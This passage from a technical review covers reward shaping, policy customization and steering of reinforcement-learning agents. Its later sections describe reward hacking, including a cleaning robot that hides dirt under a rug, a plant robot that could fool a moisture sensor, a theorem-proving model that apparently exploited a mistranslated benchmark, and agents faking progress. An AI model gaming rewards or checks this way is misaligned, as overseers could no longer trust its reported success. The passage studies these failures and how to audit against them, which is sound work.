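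Li and colleagues tested both versions in a parking simulator and found the simpler one much worse. They tested residual Q-learning in four environments. On a simulated highway, the original agent changed lanes freely to overtake, and the style was to keep to the rightmost lane. The lane score in the table runs from 0 for the leftmost lane to 1 for the rightmost. In the parking simulator, the style was to avoid touching the lines around the parking space.

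| Agent | Highway: success | Highway: lane score | Parking: success | Parking: no line touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 0.46 | 99.1% | 57.6% |
| Customized by training | 97.2% | 0.97 | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| Trained on both rewards | 96.4% | 0.97 | 99.3% | 74.2% |

The customized agents kept their success rates and followed the style at least as well as agents that had learned from the real task reward. Adopting the style reduced the highway agent's task reward by about 5 percent. In the car park, the customized agent touched the lines far less often than the one trained on both rewards. Theory doesn't predict this difference, since the two agents should be solving the same problem. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to errors in the networks.

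They also customized agents that had learned by imitating the original ones. The parking imitator succeeded only 70.9 percent of the time. Customizing it raised this to 83.6 percent, apparently because staying inside the lines also guided the car into the space. On the highway, customizing the imitator lowered its success rate from 96 to 93 percent. The frozen agent is the only source of information about the task, so its mistakes carry over to the customized agent. The customized agent also reaches situations the original rarely encountered, where the original's action probabilities may be a poor guide to what the task requires.

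Chen and colleagues use this method to train their driving agent on the style reward they infer from a person's interventions.

Residual Q-learning leaves the original network unchanged but still requires training. For the highway task, Li and colleagues also tested a version that needs no further training. At each step, a search program tried sequences of actions in a perfect copy of the simulator and scored them using the style reward and the frozen agent's log-probabilities. Over 100 episodes, it succeeded 98 percent of the time with a lane score of 0.96, as good as the trained version. But this kind of search needs a short list of possible actions, such as "change lane", so it doesn't suit continuous steering.

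### Planning with a frozen racing driver

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, extended the search to continuous actions such as steering and braking. Their planner uses the frozen policy, a style reward and a dynamics model, which is a program that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every step of play it does the following:

1. It runs the frozen agent forward inside the dynamics model, always taking the most likely action, to get a plan a few steps long.
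2. It makes thousands of copies of this plan and adds small random changes to the actions in each copy.
3. It runs each copy through the model and adds up the style reward and the weighted log-probability the frozen agent gives to each action, with later steps discounted.
4. It averages the copies into one new plan, with weights that grow exponentially with their scores.
5. It carries out the first action of the new plan, discards the rest and starts again from the next state.

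A short plan normally leaves out whatever happens after it ends. The log-probabilities largely solve this problem for the task. Over a plan of T steps in an environment without chance, the potentials cancel in the usual way, and the discounted sum of α log π is

task rewards during the plan + γ^T · V(last state) − V(first state)

The first state is the same for every plan, so only V(last state) matters, which is the frozen agent's estimate of how well the task will go from there. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for γ = 1, in terms of the probability of a whole sequence of actions, and describe the log-probabilities as a proxy for the agent's Q-values beyond the end of the plan. The frozen agent therefore supplies a good potential, which designers of short-sighted planners otherwise have to guess.

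The style reward has no such extension, so the planner does not count any style reward beyond its last step. In the two-route example, a planner that looks one step ahead from Start gives the centre a score of −0.9 + b, and chooses it only if b is above 0.9. A planner that looks two steps ahead counts both central states and chooses the centre when b is at least 0.47. Both planners still wait forever once b exceeds 1.

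The main test used GT Sophy 1.0, a racing agent that has beaten the world's best players of *Gran Turismo Sport*. GT Sophy often cuts across the grass at the edge of the track, because it can keep the car stable on simulated grass. This would be dangerous on a real track, so the style reward was a large penalty for leaving the course. Wang and colleagues had access only to the agent's policy network. They trained the dynamics model on about 2,000 laps. For a second version, they refined the model on about 100 more laps driven by the planner.

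| Driver | Lap time | Steps off course per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 s | 93.1 |
| Planner | 123.3 s | 9.0 |
| Planner with refined model | 122.9 s | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, over 80,000 laps of training | 130.0 s | 0.9 |

The planner cut the number of steps off course by 90 percent, or 95 percent with the refined model. The rest were slight touches of the boundary. Wang and colleagues call the increase in lap time marginal, although more than five seconds on a two-minute lap is a lot in racing. Staying on course must account for some of the increase, since cutting across the grass is quicker, but the test doesn't show how much. The version with further training stayed on course almost perfectly but drove very cautiously. After 2,000 laps of training, about as much data as the planner's model needed, it couldn't yet finish a lap.

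Two other planners also failed. One scored its plans by the style reward alone and went off the track at the first corner. That reward gives a car standing still on the course the same score as one that wins the race. The other planner added a known task reward but had no estimate of what would happen after the plan ended, and it couldn't finish a lap either. This is the best evidence that the frozen agent's log-probabilities do more than keep the plan close to what the agent would usually do.

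The team's tests on four simulated robots give weaker support. The planner that used the style reward alone did just as well on three of them. On a running "cheetah" that had to keep a hind leg straight, it earned a total reward of 1,940, compared with 1,936 for the full method. The likely reason is that the log-probabilities had little weight on those three robots. For the cheetah, Wang and colleagues multiplied them by one ten-millionth, which removes nearly all their influence. The cheetah must have kept running because the procedure starts every plan from the frozen agent's own actions. The four-legged "ant" was the only robot with a sizeable weight (0.01) and the only one for which the log-probabilities clearly helped. Its task was to run forwards and the style was to drift sideways. The full method earned a total of 6,847, the style-only planner 6,104 and the untouched agent 6,334.

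A planner may change the agent's behaviour only slightly, as these robots also show. When a one-legged hopper earned extra reward for height, its average height rose from 1.37 to 1.38, while an agent trained on both rewards from the start reached 1.49. The ant's sideways speed rose from 0.16 to 0.86, compared with 4.31 for an agent trained on both rewards. The planner considers only small variations on what the frozen agent already does, a few steps at a time, and a higher jump probably needs a different way of hopping. This kind of planner should suit a style close to the agent's existing behaviour, such as keeping a little further from the edge of a track.

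The method also depends on the dynamics model. Prediction errors grow with each step. Data from the frozen agent covers only the states it normally visits, so Wang and colleagues added random noise to its actions while collecting training data. They expect the method to be harder to use on a real car, because a model learned in a simulator will make errors on a real road. A game studio already has the simulator, but simulating thousands of plans at every step may take more computing power than is available for one character.

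A designer may find the planner most useful for trying out weights quickly. The designer can change a weight and watch the next lap, whereas testing each new weight on a plain style reward normally takes hours of fine-tuning.

### The link with ordinary fine-tuning

Engineers who fine-tune an agent often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. If π̂ is the new policy, the agent's reward at each step becomes

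style reward − β log(π̂(a | s)/π(a | s)) = style reward + β log π(a | s) − β log π̂(a | s)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The last term is the bonus for varied choices, and the term before it is the frozen agent's log-probability. The penalty is therefore a form of policy customization, in which one number sets both the weight of the task and the randomness of the new agent. With β = 0.2 in the two-route example, this kind of fine-tuning leads to the same agent as before, which takes the central route 91 percent of the time.

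In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make this argument and extend policy customization to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Their version trains a new policy, using the original as a reference.

Li and colleagues were sceptical of KL penalties because a policy can assign probabilities close to the original's and still fail at the task. When they added the penalty to the reward in the parking task, their learning algorithm never found a policy that could park. It also failed when they used the frozen agent's log-probabilities directly as a reward, although they had shown that this was equivalent in theory to residual Q-learning, which worked. The disagreement over KL penalties therefore seems to be more about learning algorithms than about which policy is best.

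### Adding a vector to the network's signals

A designer without a dynamics model can instead modify the network's internal signals. Poupart and colleagues do this with Policy Gradient Steering, which adds a fixed, removable vector of numbers to those signals.

To make the vector, they take a small batch of episodes, either from the frozen agent or from demonstrations, and score them with the style reward. For each decision in the batch, they calculate how the internal signals h would have to change to make the chosen action more likely. This direction is the gradient of log π(a | o) with respect to h, where o is what the agent observed. They multiply it by the style return that followed, minus a baseline, and average over the batch:

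vector = average of (style return − baseline) × gradient of log π(a | o)

The vector moves towards actions that led to more style than usual and away from actions that led to less. Ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts the network's weights in the same way, usually over many updates. Here the vector is updated once, and the weights don't change.

The designer sets the strength through a budget ε, the average KL divergence allowed between the steered and the original action probabilities:

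strength = √(2ε / (vᵀFv))

Here v is the vector, and F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to changes in the signals. A vector that moves the probabilities a lot gets a small multiplier. The formula is an approximation for small changes, but it worked well in the gridworld, where a budget of 0.1 produced a measured divergence of 0.097.

The gridworld has two routes to the goal, and steering raised the use of the upper one from 43 to 82 percent. A vector for the opposite style raised the use of the lower route from 57 to 83 percent. The average path to the goal grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps. Fine-tuning on the same data did slightly better, at 86 percent for the upper route and 92 percent for the lower. With one demonstration per route, however, steering did better than fine-tuning for the upper route (82 against 78 percent).

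Older steering methods, most of which come from work on language models, barely changed the choice of route. The best known records the network's signals during good and bad examples and adds the difference between the two averages. With one demonstration per route, the agent still took the upper route only 40 percent of the time. Both demonstrations reach the fork with the same observation, so the network's signals there are identical and their difference is zero. The signals differ only after the agent has taken a route, so the resulting vector reflects being on the upper route and has little to do with choosing it. The gradient avoids this problem because the direction that makes "up" more likely differs from the one that makes "down" more likely, even when the signals are identical.

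The agent in the two-route example would be much harder to steer, because it takes the wall route 98.9 percent of the time. About one in three batches of 100 of its own episodes would contain no central route, so the designer would need demonstrations. The divergence budget would also have to be larger. A divergence of 0.1, averaged over the two decisions on the wall route, would raise the central route only to about 22 percent, even if all of it went into the choice at Start.

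Unlike policy customization, this method does not include the task in its objective. The vector maximises the style return, and only the small budget keeps the agent near its old behaviour. If the style reward counts arrivals in central states, the agent scores highest by waiting in Centre 2, so the vector will push it towards waiting as well as towards the central route. The gridworld test avoided this conflict because both routes led to the goal.

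In chess, Poupart and colleagues steered a network trained to predict the moves of medium-strength players. They made one vector each for forks, pins and skewers, which are tactics that attack two pieces at once or one piece through another, using 40 puzzles per tactic. On new puzzles with the matching tactic, a single vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Full fine-tuning did equally well but required storing 663,552 numbers, compared with 1,152 for the vectors.

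The vectors apparently worked better together than separately. That is encouraging for a designer who wants several styles at once, but playing for forks, pins and skewers may involve a shared skill, such as looking for forcing moves. Combining two opposing styles would be a harder test.

Football gave more mixed results. The researchers took four teams of frozen agents from earlier work and steered them towards passing more, regaining possession more often or taking more shots. The best result came from a team that pressed hard and rarely passed. Its completed passes rose from 6 to about 30 per match, while fine-tuning with the same budget left them at about 5. Its average goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4, which is too small a change to mean much with so few matches.

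With vectors made from each team's own matches, the same procedure sometimes reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. One team that already completed 70 passes per match completed only 28 after steering towards passing, and the team that shot most often fell from 24 shots to 15 after steering towards shots. Possession regained barely changed for any team. Regaining the ball depends on several players, and a score for the whole team gives little indication of which player's action earned it. These results are averages over five matches and vary a great deal, but a designer can't assume that a vector will increase the behaviour it was made from.

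### Agents built to be adjusted

The interventions so far are for agents trained without style controls. A team that expects its designers to change their minds about style can build the controls in, as Capobianco and colleagues did by giving their agent the style weights as an input.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) asked in *Controllable Complementarity* whether people who play alongside such an agent value the controls. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two chefs cook and deliver soup together. Their agent earned the normal reward of 1 for every delivery by the team, plus adjustable rewards when the agent itself delivered a dish, put onions in the pot or put soup in a dish. They drew new random weights for the adjustable rewards in every training episode. They call the method Behavior Shaping, but the added rewards are plain style rewards and are not potential-based.

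When the style reward is simply added to the task reward, an extreme weight can remove the incentive to do the task. An agent with a weight of −1 on delivery earns 1 for the team's success and loses 1 for delivering the dish, so it has no reason to deliver anything. McDonald and Gonzalez wanted to avoid useless partners, so their randomly assigned conditions did not include settings that discouraged everything.

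In their first study, 59 people played with this agent and with an ordinary agent that had trained only by playing with itself. The adjustable agent's style weights were set to 0 and hidden from the players. Teams with the adjustable agent delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and most players preferred it in those kitchens. Training with many styles had apparently prepared it for the varied habits of human partners. The exception was a kitchen where one chef has to pass ingredients to the other. The style rewards covered only the receiving chef's jobs, so they added no useful variety to what the passing chef did.

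In the second study, 116 people played with the same agent under three conditions: they could set its style, see the style but not change it, or see no settings at all. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. At equal game scores, people rated the agent they controlled 1.4 points more enjoyable and 1.6 points more effective than the one with hidden settings. Compared with the agent whose settings were visible but fixed, the advantages were 0.8 and 0.9 points. Seeing the settings made the agent seem predictable, and being able to change them didn't add to this.

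Players didn't always choose the settings that scored best. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez think people wanted a partner with one clear role. Players were also more bothered when the agent ignored settings they had chosen themselves. So a style control that works only sometimes may annoy people more than a fixed style.

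The controls in such an agent cover only the styles it practised. Successor features, which Poupart and colleagues describe as a related way to adapt to changing preferences, allow more freedom. The agent learns several behaviours in advance and stores, for each one, how often it expects to meet certain features of the environment, with later occasions discounted. For the two-route example, the stored numbers would be:

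| Behaviour | Arrivals at Goal | Arrivals in central states |
|---|---|---|
| Wall route | 0.9 | 0 |
| Central route | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| Waiting forever | 0 | 10 |

When a designer supplies a new reward, the program multiplies each number in the table by the reward for that feature and adds up the results. With 10 for Goal and 0.7 for central states, the totals are 9, 9.43 and 7, so the agent takes the central route without any training. The designer can also calculate the useful range of weights from the same table instead of searching for it.

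The new reward has to be a weighted sum of features that the team chose beforehand, and the agent must already have learned the behaviour the designer wants, or one close to it. An agent trained only to reach the goal quickly would have learned only the behaviour in the first row of the table. Other methods adjust an input that the agent already takes. Preference Goal Tuning, which Poupart and colleagues compare with their own method, is for agents that take a description of their goal as input. It keeps the network frozen and adjusts the description until the agent's behaviour matches the preferences a person showed when choosing between episodes. Each new style still requires some optimisation.

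## What does the guarantee leave unprotected?

Policy invariance means that exact shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward. If the designer made a mistake in that reward, the best policy for it may be one that nobody wanted, and shaping preserves that policy too.

Suppose a household robot has to water a plant. Its task reward is 10 when a moisture sensor in the pot reads "wet", which ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The robot can walk to the tap, fill a can, walk to the pot and pour, which takes four steps and returns 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. It can also walk straight to the pot and dip the sensor in the saucer underneath, which takes two steps and returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Because dipping the sensor has the higher return, a robot that learns this task perfectly will do that instead of watering the plant.

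To speed up training, the designer gives every position beside the pot a potential of 5 and everything else 0.

| Behaviour | Rewards with shaping | Return with shaping | Return without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0, 0, 4.5, 5 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Dip the sensor | 4.5, 5 | 9 | 9 |

The returns are the same as before, but a new robot now receives 4.5 for its first step to the pot. Without shaping it would earn nothing until it happened to dip the sensor, so shaping will probably help it discover the trick sooner. A different potential might lead it to the tap first, but dipping the sensor would still be the best policy.

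A plain penalty of 2 for dipping the sensor would make watering the better choice, because dipping would then return only 7.2. Potential-based shaping can't make this correction, because it prevents helpful changes to the best policy as well as harmful ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from flawed environments. Designers generally have to change what they reward to fix the first, and repair bugs or add constraints to fix the second, and shaping does none of these.

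### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 × 5 grid world with a deliberate loophole. It contains four dirty cells and a bin. A robot can move, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. At each step, the robot earns the change in a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, which Osei calls the proxy reward. The true reward, which the robot never receives, is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

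Covering dirt and vacuuming it up both raise the sensor's count by 1, and taking the dirt to the bin adds nothing. Osei confirmed the loophole with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt got the maximum sensor score of 24 but a true reward of 0, while the policy that delivered dirt to the bin got a sensor score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6.

The learning robot also received potential-based shaping. The potential rose as the robot approached the nearest dirt or, when carrying dirt, the bin. Osei added this because the robot found neither cleaning nor covering through ordinary exploration within a practical amount of training. But the potential also led the robot to the dirt, where it could cover the cell with a single action. Shaping therefore probably helped it find the exploit, although Osei didn't compare robots trained with and without shaping.

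After 500 episodes, the robot covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 for each cell it covered and for dirt it was still carrying when the episode ended.

| Final policy | Sensor reward with shaping | Penalties added |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor's count | 23 | 23 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units of dirt delivered | 0 | 2 of 4 |

The second robot stopped covering dirt and delivered half of it. Osei writes that it abandoned none, but also reports one penalised event with no covering, so the robot must have ended the episode holding a unit of dirt. The first robot's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since covering two cells should raise the sensor's count from 20 to 22.

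It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. The second robot trained for 800 episodes, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the first robot's. The penalties removed the incentive to cheat, but the robot apparently still needed the demonstrations to learn to clean honestly. Both robots were also trained and tested on a single layout.

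Osei proved that the penalties measure the loophole exactly:

rise in the sensor's count = units delivered + penalised events

If a program stopped each episode after K penalised events, the robot would have to deliver at least the rise in the sensor's count minus K. Osei didn't train this version. The equation also holds for a robot that does nothing. It relies on the penalties covering every way to cheat, which they do in this world, but a designer can rarely be sure of that in a larger one.

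### Training, unfinished agents and side effects

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, not how an agent learns them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimate of progress as the potential and describes the invariance result as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". A bad potential can slow learning without limit or steer exploration away from useful states.

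They checked a three-state problem under four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the rewards, and the best policy never changed. The return they report for one case (0.71) implies a nonzero potential at the end of the episode, which violates the theorem's conditions, so that case wasn't a proper test. In their only training experiment, they switched shaping off because the language model ran too slowly, so it is unknown whether the model's scores would speed up learning.

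Behaviour during training matters most for a real robot, which can break things before it has learned the task. Early in training, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's simulated agents died in lava more than twice as often with one exact potential as without shaping.

Many agents never learn an optimal policy, and the theorem doesn't determine which policy they learn instead. Osei's first robot covered only two of the four dirty cells, although covering all four would have earned more. A designer may also miss a loophole because the agent hasn't found it yet. A robot that hasn't discovered the saucer may water the plant in every test, then start dipping the sensor after more training.

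*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* quotes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, which applies to rewards that correlate with what the designer wants under some reference policy, such as the one already in use. Such a reward is hackable if its best policy achieves less of what the designer wants than the reference policy does. Exact shaping does not change the best policy, so it can neither cause nor repair this failure.

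The task reward may also ignore damage. Suppose someone removes the saucer, and the robot can carry the can to the pot over tiles or over a rug, where it spills water. Both routes take four steps and return 7.29, so both are optimal. If the designer gives a wet rug a potential of −5, the robot loses 4.5 when it spills the water and gains 5 one step later, when the episode ends. After discounting, the gain cancels the loss, even though the rug is still wet.

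### One reward to audit instead of two

A guarantee against new errors is still worth having, because without it a designer who adds a style reward has to check both rewards and how they interact. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write reward programs, and they acknowledge that these programs carry no guarantee because nothing forces them into the potential-based form.

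With exact shaping, the designer needs to check only the task reward for loopholes. Osei makes this argument for the cleaning world, where shaping could not add a second source of conflict between the sensor and the real aim.

This protection is most useful when the added signal is unreliable. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took their potential from a vision-language model, which reads images and text. Their program gives the model two camera images of a simulated robot arm and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A network is trained on these answers to score single images, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for a designer's choices between clips. The program scales the scores to between 0 and 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and uses them as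 the potential. Whenever the network changes, the program recalculates the stored shaping rewards.

The models were kept small to save computing power, and they were often wrong. Across seven tasks they were right 48 to 75 percent of the time, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5 percent. One model chose the second image in at least 80 percent of comparisons on some tasks, although every pair appeared in both orders.

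Even so, agents learned faster with shaping than with the goal reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly faster in the two where the answers were no better than chance. Adding a learned score directly to the goal reward worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in three others. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. When every answer was wrong, agents learned slowly at first but still learned to open a door.

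Müller and Kudenko describe their method as inherently resilient to reward hacking, which is true of errors in the potential but not of errors in the goal reward. Their goal reward offered little to exploit because it was based on the exact position of each object in the simulator. If it relied on a camera to detect whether the door was open, an agent could still learn to make a closed door register as open, and shaping might help it do so.

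### When the agent is a language model

Researchers now use similar rewards to train language models that work in steps. A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. The model can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image, which sometimes helps and sometimes misleads it. During training, a program makes the model answer once before it uses this tool and once afterwards. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. This has the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, where the potential is the score the model would get if it answered at that point.

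A crop that corrects a wrong answer earns 2, and a crop that changes nothing earns 0. When Feng and colleagues instead added the two scores, a crop that corrected a wrong answer earned 0, while a model could earn 2 by writing the right answer early so that both tests copied it. Models trained this way improved fastest at first but ended with lower training accuracy than ordinary GRPO. They averaged 67.5 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0 for the full method. Across all 12 benchmarks, the full method averaged 68.1 percent and the best competing tool-using model 63.7.

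Feng and colleagues call their use of the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". GRPO rescales the difference within each group and applies it to the whole attempt rather than each step, and the test answers only approximate the value of a state. The method also counts only the change across the tool call. A model that reasons its way to a wrong answer and then corrects it with a crop earns 2, while one that was right throughout earns 0. Exact shaping would also have deducted reward when the model moved to the wrong answer.

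Theorem proving offers more reliable feedback. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language with a program that checks every step. They rewarded complete proofs and also scored each step. Every step of an accepted proof received 1. In a rejected proof, each step before the first error received −0.05 and each later step received −0.1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts.

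| Model and benchmark | Before training | Complete-proof reward only | Step rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The gains are small, and STP-Lean had none on ProofNet. Step rewards can also fail to penalize a poor strategy. On one olympiad problem, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called an arithmetic tool that couldn't handle the result, but only the tool call counted as an error.

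Kim and Yun claim no formal guarantee and use potential-based shaping only as a conceptual framework. The ideal potential would be the probability of completing the current partial proof, but they don't know it, so they use fixed scores. They show how to write the step rewards of any single attempt as changes in a potential, which can be done for any list of numbers. The theorem needs one potential that fits every attempt, but here the same opening step earns 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. Their algorithm also credits each step with its own reward without adding later ones, so the potentials cannot cancel.

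Even a proof checker needs auditing when it is used as a task reward. Rute and Zhu (2025) discussed a benchmark problem that had been mistranslated into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it by exploiting the mistake, and Zhu suspected that the model had learned to do this during reinforcement learning. Rute (2025) also asked the developers to recheck proofs that might rely on a bug in Lean itself, though probably only one MiniF2F result would change. The audit tool *ProofGate* checks, among other things, which axioms a proof uses and how well the formal statement matches the original problem.

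Exact shaping has a practical drawback with GRPO. If the algorithm compares only the undiscounted totals of whole attempts from the same start, shaping adds the same amount to each and provides no new information. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, deliberately give up the guarantee for this reason. They train language models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from damaged files. After every turn, a program compares the files with a hidden correct version and gives them a potential Φ between 0 and 1. A whole attempt earns

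reward = (1 if it passes the final check) + 0.25 × final Φ

Exact shaping would subtract the final Φ. Keeping the final Φ lets a model learn from groups in which every attempt fails, which would be 92 percent of groups of eight at a 1 percent success rate. A passing attempt still earns more than any failing one, but a model that passes less often can earn more on average. A model that passes 10 percent of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 60 percent of the way averages 0.15.

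After training, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 percent of tasks on the team's main benchmark within five attempts, up from 17 percent and level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the team rewarded a smaller model with Φ itself after every turn, instead of the change in Φ, more attempts ran out of space before submitting an answer, much like an agent that waits in Centre 2.

Because the final potential remains part of the reward, Hu and colleagues again have to audit two rewards. They test each potential against 14 ways of faking progress, all of which must score 0. They also keep the potential's code separate from the final checker's so that a fault in one doesn't carry over to the other.
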